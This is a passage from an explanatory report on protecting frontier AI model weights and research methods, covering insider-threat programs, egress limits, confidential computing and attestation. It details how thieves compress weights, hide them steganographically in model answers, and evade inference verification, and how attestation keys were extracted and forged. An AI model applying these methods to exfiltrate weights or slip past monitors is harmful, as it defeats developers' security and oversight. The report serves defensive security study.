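At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer argued that Ding "never used" the documents and did not transfer them or try to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for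 stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

On September 1, Ding was sentenced to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). His appeal was under way, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

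Courts have been much harsher in other cases. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company developing missile-detection technology, was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice. But an AI developer shouldn't rely on the threat of prison to deter its staff. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted a description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still went unnoticed for more than a year and a half, and a more careful thief might have gone undetected for longer.

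### Vetting, monitoring and departures

RAND's list for SL3 includes an insider-threat program, with a team and procedures for preventing and detecting theft by people with legitimate access. Such a program usually begins with vetting new employees, which can expose false credentials or an undisclosed employer. Vetting does little about people who decide to steal after they are hired, and Ding began copying files three years after Google hired him. Repeated checks would help more. Google's contract barred employees from running a competing business, but the company relied on Ding to disclose his. An occasional search of company registers and investor events might have found it.

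Monitoring software can compare what people do with their own past behavior and that of their colleagues, but it can raise too many false alarms. If a system monitors 3,000 honest employees and wrongly flags 1% of them each month, investigators have 30 innocent people to clear, and in most months there is no thief to find. After a year they may stop looking closely. A decoy gives a more reliable signal. The company plants a file that looks like model weights and that nobody has a reason to open, so any attempt to read it deserves attention. RAND includes decoys at SL3, and also advises telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights. That should deter some thefts, though it also gives a determined thief reason to be careful.

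Employees who leave may want to take their work with them. When someone resigns, the company should end their access to weights the same day, recover their devices, and search their activity over the previous year or more. Google left Ding's network access open for three days after he resigned, although it already knew that he had sent company files to a personal account.

### Bribery and coercion

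Vetting and monitoring are meant to catch employees who pose a threat, but attackers will also target some employees. People have spied for money, as the FBI agent Robert Hanssen did, or out of political conviction, as the US intelligence analyst Ana Montes did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a common form of extortion in which the attacker persuades someone to break a seemingly minor rule, then reveals that the breach was serious or even criminal and threatens to report them unless they cooperate. Spies also start long romantic relationships to get information, and they have plenty of opportunities to do so in AI research because the field is small and holds frequent conferences.

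The best protection against this kind of trap is probably to let employees admit mistakes early without losing their jobs. A person who has already told the security team about a small breach is much harder to blackmail with it. Staff also need someone to call when a stranger offers them money or asks odd questions. Two-person approval also helps, because threatening one engineer is no longer enough to get the weights. A company can do much less when a foreign state threatens an employee's relatives abroad, and should then ask the government for help.

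An insider program can also do harm if managers use it to find out who has complained to a regulator or journalist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at the second of their five levels, so that it is in place before the heavier monitoring of the third.

### Research know-how

Ding's files contained secrets that are much harder to secure than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND in July 2026, call them algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that, about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief without the chips or engineers to use a stolen method could still sell it.

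The study draws on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed remotely. It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 study of weights. The researchers count 38 of the vectors as inherited and six as new. That count is a little too neat, because the new list leaves out some of the old vectors, such as distillation, and includes others, such as seduction, that had no entry of their own in 2024. The six they mark as new are:

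- information that former employees carry away
- conversations in which a spy draws out secrets
- surveillance from outside the building
- hidden cameras and microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later

Most of these would be almost useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but a brief conversation can reveal a valuable idea. Listening devices have worked in other fields. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted them in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil worth billions of dollars. The experts thought the most serious threat was attacks through people, including employees who give something away by accident. They also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

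Each of the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) should stop the attacker class with the same number. Each also assumes that the company has met the corresponding level for weights, so the table shows only additions:

| Level | Examples of added measures | Separation between research projects |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI models for internal tests, intrusion detection | None added |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, managed phones, exit procedures | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
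| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels, no personal devices, limits on copying text and taking screenshots | Formal compartments with member lists and confidentiality agreements |
| ISL4 | Shielded rooms, travel rules, compulsory vacations | Encryption between compartments |
| ISL5 | No remote work, government-style vetting, living quarters on site | Nobody belongs to two of the top compartments |

The ISL3 limits on copying text address the method Ding used. Compulsory vacations, also on the list, give a replacement the chance to notice something the regular employee has been hiding.

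Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank the measures within a level, but they say companies can probably start on the first three levels now, whichever attackers they expect. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and the main concern at ISL2 is to leave no gaps. A company that may need more later should also start planning its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, because these take the longest.

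A company can confine its weights to a few machines, but not its methods, which also appear in messages, slides and whiteboard sketches. Caps on outgoing data can't stop someone from leaking a secret that fits in a paragraph. The study therefore relies mainly on compartments, which limit how much any one person can reveal. If a company divides ten important methods evenly among five teams, a spy in one team learns two of them.

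Such restrictions slow research, because many advances come from combining ideas from different projects. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures were effective but burdensome, and disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden. Those with a background in intelligence generally considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted this. A company can protect some methods less strictly than others. Some give it an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor finds the same thing, and those hardly justify a shielded room.

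When employees leave, know-how is harder to protect than weights. A company can take back a laptop, but the engineer still remembers which experiments worked. California, where many of these companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Confidentiality agreements remain valid, but it is difficult to prove that someone used a remembered idea.

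AI tools can also leak secrets between compartments. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may suggest a confidential technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that outsiders could also exploit a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and passwords from private projects. A company that divides its research into compartments should therefore give an assistant only the access its user has, even though this makes the assistant less helpful.

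## Limiting how fast weights could be copied out

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Because model weights are a very large file, a cap can slow down both an intruder who gets past the access controls and an employee who has permission to read the weights. It doesn't prevent distillation, which doesn't require the weights, or theft on a physical drive. But if the thief has to use the network, a tight enough cap protects the weights even if nobody notices the attempt.

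Ryan Greenblatt argued for such caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Most secrets, such as emails and source code, are small compared with the ordinary traffic around them, but model weights are much larger. A page of text takes about 3 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte model is as big as 330 million pages. A server that only answers questions in text sends out far less than that, so the defender can set a cap that allows the answers through but makes copying the weights very slow.

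### Limits in software and in hardware

A software limit runs on a gateway that all outgoing traffic passes through. The gateway gives each machine an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. Each outgoing packet uses some of it, and when it runs out, packets wait. A software limit is cheap and easy to adjust, but an intruder who takes over the gateway can also adjust the limit.

A hardware limit physically caps how fast data can leave over the outgoing link. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth, which an intruder can't change through software. Redwood Research adds that a developer could split the light in the outgoing fiber and send it to several independently built meters, so that an intruder would have to tamper with all of them to hide a leak. Prompts and software updates can come in on a separate fast cable, ideally one that only carries data inward.

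The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out controls for RAND's highest security level, recommends that systems needing large volumes of data run inside the protected area. For example, an automated test that generates a million answers then has to send only the score outside.

### Capping one server or a whole service

The time a thief needs is simple to calculate:

time = file size ÷ permitted rate

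Copying out a model of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. If the security team needs a week to find the intruder, the intruder will have the whole model at the faster rate and about 8% of it at the slower one.

The lowest practical cap depends on how much data the model legitimately sends. About 17 bits are enough to identify one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second needs to send about 170 kilobits per second. At that rate, copying out one terabyte would take about 545 days. The developer could set the cap just above this rate without slowing any customer's service, provided that a machine outside the cap converts the tokens to text, which takes up about twice as much space.

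A popular service might run 1,000 such servers, which together would send 170 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in 13 hours. A single cap on the whole service would have to allow at least this much, so it would barely slow a thief who could use the full allowance. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day in February 2024. That is roughly 280 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte every three and a half days.

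Separate caps on each server help only if the thief controls few of them. Someone who controls all 1,000 can take a different thousandth of the file from each and finish in the same 13 hours. Small leaks also add up. In the LessWrong discussion of *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one commenter calculated that a 0.64-terabyte model leaking 128 bytes per user session would take about 46 years to copy out at 10 million sessions a month, or five and a half months at a billion sessions a month.

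### Making the answers smaller

A developer can lower the cap further by compressing the model's output. In the scheme Redwood Research describes, the protected machines and the customer-facing machines both hold a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each next token of the answer, and the protected machines send only enough information to correct its predictions. A token to which the weaker model gave a 50% chance takes one bit to send, and one to which it gave a 0.1% chance takes about ten.

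Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token might be possible, but called himself "radically uncertain". *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) has since measured compression on real chatbot conversations. An open model with 7 billion weights shrank the text to 18% of its original size, and versions fine-tuned for particular topics shrank it to 9%, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. At 9%, the service with 1,000 servers would need about 15 megabits per second, and copying out a terabyte would take six days instead of 13 hours. At Greenblatt's 0.1 bits, it would take 93 days.

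The same researchers tried a much more extreme method. A small model drafts an answer and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the protected machines. This fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had failed and the large one could solve on easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On the easier benchmarks, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain there came from making it check its own work. The large model could also see the correct solutions during these tests, which it couldn't do when serving customers. Ordinary text compression is much closer to being usable.

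### How far a thief can compress the weights

Thieves can also compress the weights. RAND advises developers to set their caps as if the weights took up at most a tenth of their actual size, because a 4-bit copy works reasonably well and even a quarter of some models might be dangerous.

Brown and colleagues tested how small the weights file could get. Ordinary quantisation has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. They divided the weights into small groups, built a codebook of typical groups, and replaced each group with the number of the closest entry. For example, eight 16-bit weights take 128 bits, but an entry number in a 256-entry codebook takes 8 bits, or one bit per weight. They then encoded the remaining error the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model a little more to restore its quality.

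The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%:

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Original score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
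| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 70.5 | 48.5 |

At 14-fold compression, the smaller model's scores fell slightly and the larger model's fell much more. The two are hard to compare, though, because the researchers repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens of training, compared with a billion for the smaller one. The paper's claim of 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" is stronger than these scores support. Its figure of 160-fold for Llama-3-70B is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the researchers did not run full evaluations of that model. Larger models did tend to compress with less error, so a frontier model might lose less performance than these small ones, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it would.

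At 1.15 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes 144 gigabytes. The arithmetic then looks like this:

| Bits per weight | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | From one server at 170 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 3 years |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 545 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 272 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days | 78 days |

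A developer who expected to have 93 days might therefore have 13. Compressing the server's answers to 9% of their size and lowering its cap to match would more than make up for this, extending the 78 days in the last row to about two and a half years.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

If the developer inspects outgoing traffic, a thief can't simply send the file. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has taken over the servers, opens many customer accounts, and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. For example, the choice between two synonyms can carry one bit. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography. They estimate the number of days needed as

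*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a probability *p* of catching the thief each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

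The researchers assume a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, up to 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of up to 10%, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. Using the upper figures, the formula gives these times and chances of success:

| Daily output per account | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| The same plus one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
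| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.4 hours (over 99.9%) |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours (over 99.9%) | 7 minutes (over 99.9%) |

The kind of output matters even more than compression, so a developer can keep the language model behind a narrow link that carries only text, and generate images, voice and video on other machines.

The estimated chances of a successful theft are probably too high. A theft that takes 188 days with 200,000 accounts would take 51 years with 2,000. The estimates also assume a 0.1% daily chance of detection however much data the thief sends, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per weight, slightly less than the level at which the smaller Qwen model lost eight points.

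Brown and colleagues also tested three defenses that alter the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%. Another defense regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could largely undo this with standard matrix methods, although recovering all the layers at once was harder than recovering one.

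They preferred the third, a watermark that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. But they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it, and the thief in their scenario would also have compressed the weights. To read the watermark, the developer needs the stolen copy, which a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to provide.

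### Recomputing a sample of the answers

A developer can also make it harder to hide data in a model's answers. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. If a thief has changed some words to carry hidden data, the answers won't match.

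Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turned this into a working check:

1. The service logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample that the thief can't predict.
3. The server runs the model over each sampled answer and scores how plausible each token is, given the seed.
4. The security team investigates machines or accounts with too many implausible tokens.

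The match isn't perfect because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. In the researchers' experiments, this left more than one plausible choice for about 2% of tokens. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those choices, and a choice between two plausible tokens can carry one bit.

With a Qwen model of 30 billion weights, the check cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, slowing the theft at least 200-fold. Copying out a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief first compressed the model to 144 gigabytes, the 200 days would fall to 29. In the text-only case above, lowering the hidden share from 10% to 0.5% would increase the time from 188 days to about ten years.

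The paper gives two different rates of false alarms. The abstract puts the rate below 10^-2, or one token in a hundred, while the main text gives 10^-2 percent, or one in ten thousand. About 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at the lower rate, and almost all would at the higher rate. Either way, the security team has to look for patterns across many answers, and the researchers leave it to each developer to decide how.

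Rechecking 1% of answers would add very roughly 0.25% to the computing bill. The checking server already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating them one by one. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Building and guarding the separate server and its logs would probably cost more than the computing.

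The guarantee holds only if the thief does not control the checking server, alter the logs, choose the seeds, or send signals in other ways, such as through the timing of messages. The experiments covered only text and used prompts from ordinary conversations, and a thief might find prompts that leave more tokens open to choice. The 200-fold slowdown applies to a thief who is trying to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind being caught can send data at full speed and hope to finish before anyone reacts, so the developer still needs an egress limit.

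### Whether the limits are worth the trouble

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others said it didn't work and would severely obstruct normal use.

RAND's suggested limits help explain the disagreement. At SL3, RAND proposes that researchers who run their own code on the weights should be able to send out data equal to less than 1% of the model's size per year, for example through a link that carries 400 kilobytes an hour. Someone who needs only test scores and charts could work with this. At SL4, hardware should limit all continuous connections from a protected system to perhaps 5% of the model's size per year, which is about 25 kilobits per second for a two-terabyte model. One server producing 10,000 tokens a second would fit under this cap if it compressed its answers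 to 9% of their original size, but a commercial data center full of such servers would exceed it.

The optimists are therefore probably right about research systems and models with few users, while the sceptics are probably right about a mass-market service that sends images and video. In 2024, Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who said he was not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defense but offer no strong guarantee.

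Anthropic uses egress limits, according to the verification study by Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works there. They cite the company's May 2025 announcement of stronger security measures. Other developers may use such limits without saying so, and they have good reason to keep the exact rate secret, since a thief could use it to work out how long a theft would take. The researchers also thank a colleague for lessons from implementing their check on answers "in real-world settings", but don't name the company.

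### How limits fail

A cap protects only the routes it covers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a thief who breaks into a backup service, takes an encrypted copy of the weights, and then needs only the key from the protected servers. A typical key is 256 bits long and would pass through even a 400-kilobyte-an-hour link in less than a second. Fine-tuning jobs can also save checkpoints to a shared folder outside the protected area, and a developer with valid credentials can upload one from there to external storage.

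Exceptions to the speed limit are another weakness. Moving a two-terabyte model to a new data center would take half a year at 1 megabit per second, so someone has to open a faster link or carry the files on a drive. RAND wants a senior executive among the people who approve each such copy. The company should also make each exception expire automatically, or people may forget to close the faster link.

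Individual allowances can also add up to a large leak. RAND suggests giving approved researchers 1 gigabyte of output a month each and capping the number of accounts at, for example, 50. A thief would need 12 years to leak a 144-gigabyte copy through one account, but three months through all 50. The company therefore also needs a limit on the combined total, and RAND's limit of 1% a year would provide one.

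Some of these failures are visible in the gateway's logs. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second should send about 1.8 gigabytes a day in compact form, so if the network equipment records 5 gigabytes, someone should investigate the difference. An exception that never expired shows up as traffic above the normal cap. RAND also advises watching for unusually long connections, sudden increases in their number, and output that people can't read. The system should add up activity across each customer's sessions and across all customers, because a thief with thousands of accounts can keep each one looking normal.

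The gateway can't record a theft through a forgotten route that bypasses it. The evidence is more likely to be in the storage logs, which may show that a program read the whole weight file or restored a backup when nobody had approved a copy. Comparing these logs with the list of approved copies can expose the theft, but only if the intruder can't edit the logs. At SL4, RAND recommends sending logs over a one-way link to a separate network, so that someone who takes over the servers can't erase earlier records.

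## Protecting weights while the model is running

Egress limits slow a thief who can already read the weights. Confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data from whoever operates the machine, should stop the thief from reading the weights.

A server has to decrypt the weights before using them, because processors can't do useful amounts of arithmetic on encrypted numbers. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights pass through main memory, cross a link to the GPU (the chip that does most of the computation) and stay in the GPU's memory for as long as the service runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who or what might read them on the way: the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine into virtual ones), another customer on the same machine, or someone with physical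 access.

### From start-up to decryption

Confidential computing needs a main processor with a protected mode, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and a GPU with a matching one. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host never receives. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on NVIDIA's H100, partly by intercepting messages between its components, because NVIDIA has published few details. In outline:

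1. The GPU starts from code that nobody can change after manufacture. It checks NVIDIA's signature on each further piece of firmware and records a hash of it.
2. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings, using a key that depends on a secret fused into that chip. The main processor signs a similar report on the virtual machine. These signed reports are the attestation.
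4. A verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers, that the certificates are still valid, and that the hashes match approved values.
5. A key-release service then sends the virtual machine the key to the weights.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into a region of memory that the host can't read.

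When the virtual machine shuts down, the system destroys the session keys and wipes the GPU's protected memory.

The encryption on the link includes a counter, so the same data looks different each time it crosses. An attacker who records a message and sends it again gets an error, because the counter has changed.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it has flaws. An intruder who breaks into the program that serves the model is already inside the protected area, and Gu and colleagues note that this undermines the GPU's protection too. The list of approved hashes also needs guarding, because an engineer who could add to it could have the key sent to a program that copies the weights. Changing the list should therefore require a second person's approval, just like releasing a key.

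### What current chips cover

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, for up to eight GPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack for the newer Vera Rubin NVL72.

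Eight Blackwell B200 GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A trillion-weight model fits at 8 bits per weight, with room for the conversations it is processing. At 16 bits, it has to run on several servers, and this hardware doesn't encrypt the network traffic between them.

Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements over the H100. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that Hopper and Blackwell both control access to this memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because encrypting them would make the GPU too slow. Until NVIDIA settles the point, a developer should assume that anyone who gets past the access controls can read the weights.

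NVIDIA's protection excludes "sophisticated physical attacks." Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which would probably destroy the chip. But NVIDIA does aim to cover "basic" physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the goal is to prevent an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to observe its traffic, from leaking data from the GPU link or main memory. However, Intel and AMD don't promise this for main memory, which belongs to their processors.

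### Attacks on the protected hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that used interposers on main memory: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The first two worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to current Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the interposer for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They needed physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

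These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values and eventually work out a secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel machine's attestations, even though Intel's checks rated that machine as fully up to date. With the key they could forge attestation reports for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's checks while running programs without any protection, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different machine as their own.

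Forging an attestation is worse than reading one server's memory. A key-release service checks a remote machine's attestation before sending it the key to the weights, so a thief with a forged one could get the key sent to an ordinary computer.

In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix needs new hardware. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write. Intel dropped that variation on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

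In a guarded data center, an attacker has to get an interposer into a server without anyone noticing. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure location, or releasing secrets only to individually listed processors. A developer that knows every processor it uses can keep such a list, which makes a signing key from any other machine useless. The remaining danger is a technician with access to a listed server. Getting that access is harder than buying the parts, which fit within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker.

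Other attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, launched in 2021. The chip uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestations. A developer should therefore stop accepting attestations from processors with a known flaw of this kind.

Gu and colleagues found milder problems on the H100. The contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but some of the information around them was not, so a hostile host could follow the driver's activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The host could also use transfer times to roughly estimate how much data was moving. None of this exposed the weights, but the researchers couldn't assess the route that ordinary AI programs use because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. They reported their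 findings to NVIDIA.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same B200 server with and without protection. Protection slowed inference by about 1% to 3% when inference was well configured, and by 30% to 40% when it was poorly configured.

The GPU does its arithmetic on decrypted numbers, so the arithmetic is no slower. The delay comes from passing data and commands in and out. Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test in which each step of the model needed about 181 commands, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

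Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% of its speed, because the GPUs exchange much more data. If computing for a training run costs $100 million, a 10% loss of speed adds about $11 million. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across several servers, which a frontier model needs.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance on the newer B300. Its table shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 settings, with an average just under 4%. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be useful. Jain and colleagues cite delays of 10% to 20% from research in 2024 and 2025. Many developers would probably accept even these delays to protect their most valuable models.

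### Hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is software for servers with or without confidential computing. It is meant for a thief who gets raw bytes from outside the serving software, for example by tapping the link to the GPU or reading its memory from another machine on the same network. AI software normally loads a model's layers in order and stores each in one long block, which makes it easy to tell what the bytes are. CloakLM makes three changes:

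- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights across GPU memory in pieces of 2 megabytes.
- It fills idle capacity on the link with dummy traffic.

The researchers first used a known attack to copy GPU memory from an unprotected server, and rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. Those 64 megabytes consist of 32 pieces, which have about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders.

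That number is reassuring only if the thief tries orders blindly. Each piece still contains readable weights, so a thief might match pieces by their statistical patterns or test a few at a time. The researchers didn't try either attack. They say their aim is to make theft harder rather than to keep the weights secret.

The link-tapping attack was tested only in simulation, on a small classifier that sorts inputs into two groups. Shuffling the layers cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than chance. Dummy traffic was less effective. It raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to a little over eight minutes, and few security teams could respond that quickly.

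CloakLM is an extra layer of protection that adds very little overhead. It made no measurable difference to response times on models of 8 to 30 billion weights. The dummy traffic added 9 seconds to loading the smallest model and 36 seconds to loading the largest, and scattering the weights took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The main limit is that CloakLM relies on the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers being secure. An intruder who controls those can look up where each piece is, so CloakLM does nothing about the software break-ins that AI has made easier.

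### Modules that only run the model

Gekker and colleagues go much further and propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them. Banks already use devices like this for cryptographic keys. The user can send a prompt and get an answer, but the device has no command for reading the weights.

Confidential computing today depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them might expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. It would keep the weights in a write-once store, separate from the memory for prompts and answers, with fixed connections between the two. A second circuit would monitor for operations that shouldn't occur. Because the device would be so simple, engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections hold,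 which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

Nobody has built a tamper-resistant module that can run a large AI model. Existing devices for protecting cryptographic keys contain fairly simple chips, while this module would need the power of a full GPU inside a sealed case. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would alone take 18 months to four years, and they think the complete module is several years away. They suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss. Designers also need a way to update the firmware without weakening the protection.

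Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation. It could return less information with each answer, add noise, or monitor for suspicious patterns of questions, but Gekker and colleagues consider preventing distillation an open problem. Researchers who need to retrain a model or examine its internals also couldn't use an inference-only module, so their copies would need other protection.

### Running the model on someone else's machines

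A bank or government may want to use a closed model without sending its data to the developer. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for this. The developer sends the encrypted model to the customer's machines, and a key-release service provides the key only after attestation. The customer controls what goes into the model, where the answers go and what the system logs. The developer doesn't see the prompts or answers.

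The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an open standard for the same purpose. The developer signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the machine first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The machine's attestation ties that challenge to the software it is running, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The broker then encrypts the key so that only that running program can decrypt it. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change, but this can't recover weights that somebody has already copied out.

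OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. Passing them shows that the logic works as written, but not that any real chip protects the weights. The broker also cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen key, the weakness that TEE.fail exploited.

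| Option | Attackers it should stop | Main gaps | Availability | On someone else's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Host administrators; intruders on the host | Physical attacks; flaws in the serving software | Now | Reasonable in a guarded cloud data center; weak against a customer who can open the server |
| CloakLM | Outsiders who copy raw memory or link traffic | Anyone who controls the host | Research software | No protection against whoever controls the host |
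| Weight Custody Manifest | Hosts that try to run the model on unapproved machines | Stolen attestation keys | Developer preview | Designed for this, but only as strong as the chips |
| Secure weight module | States, including many of their physical attacks | Distillation | Probably several years away | Could make this much safer |

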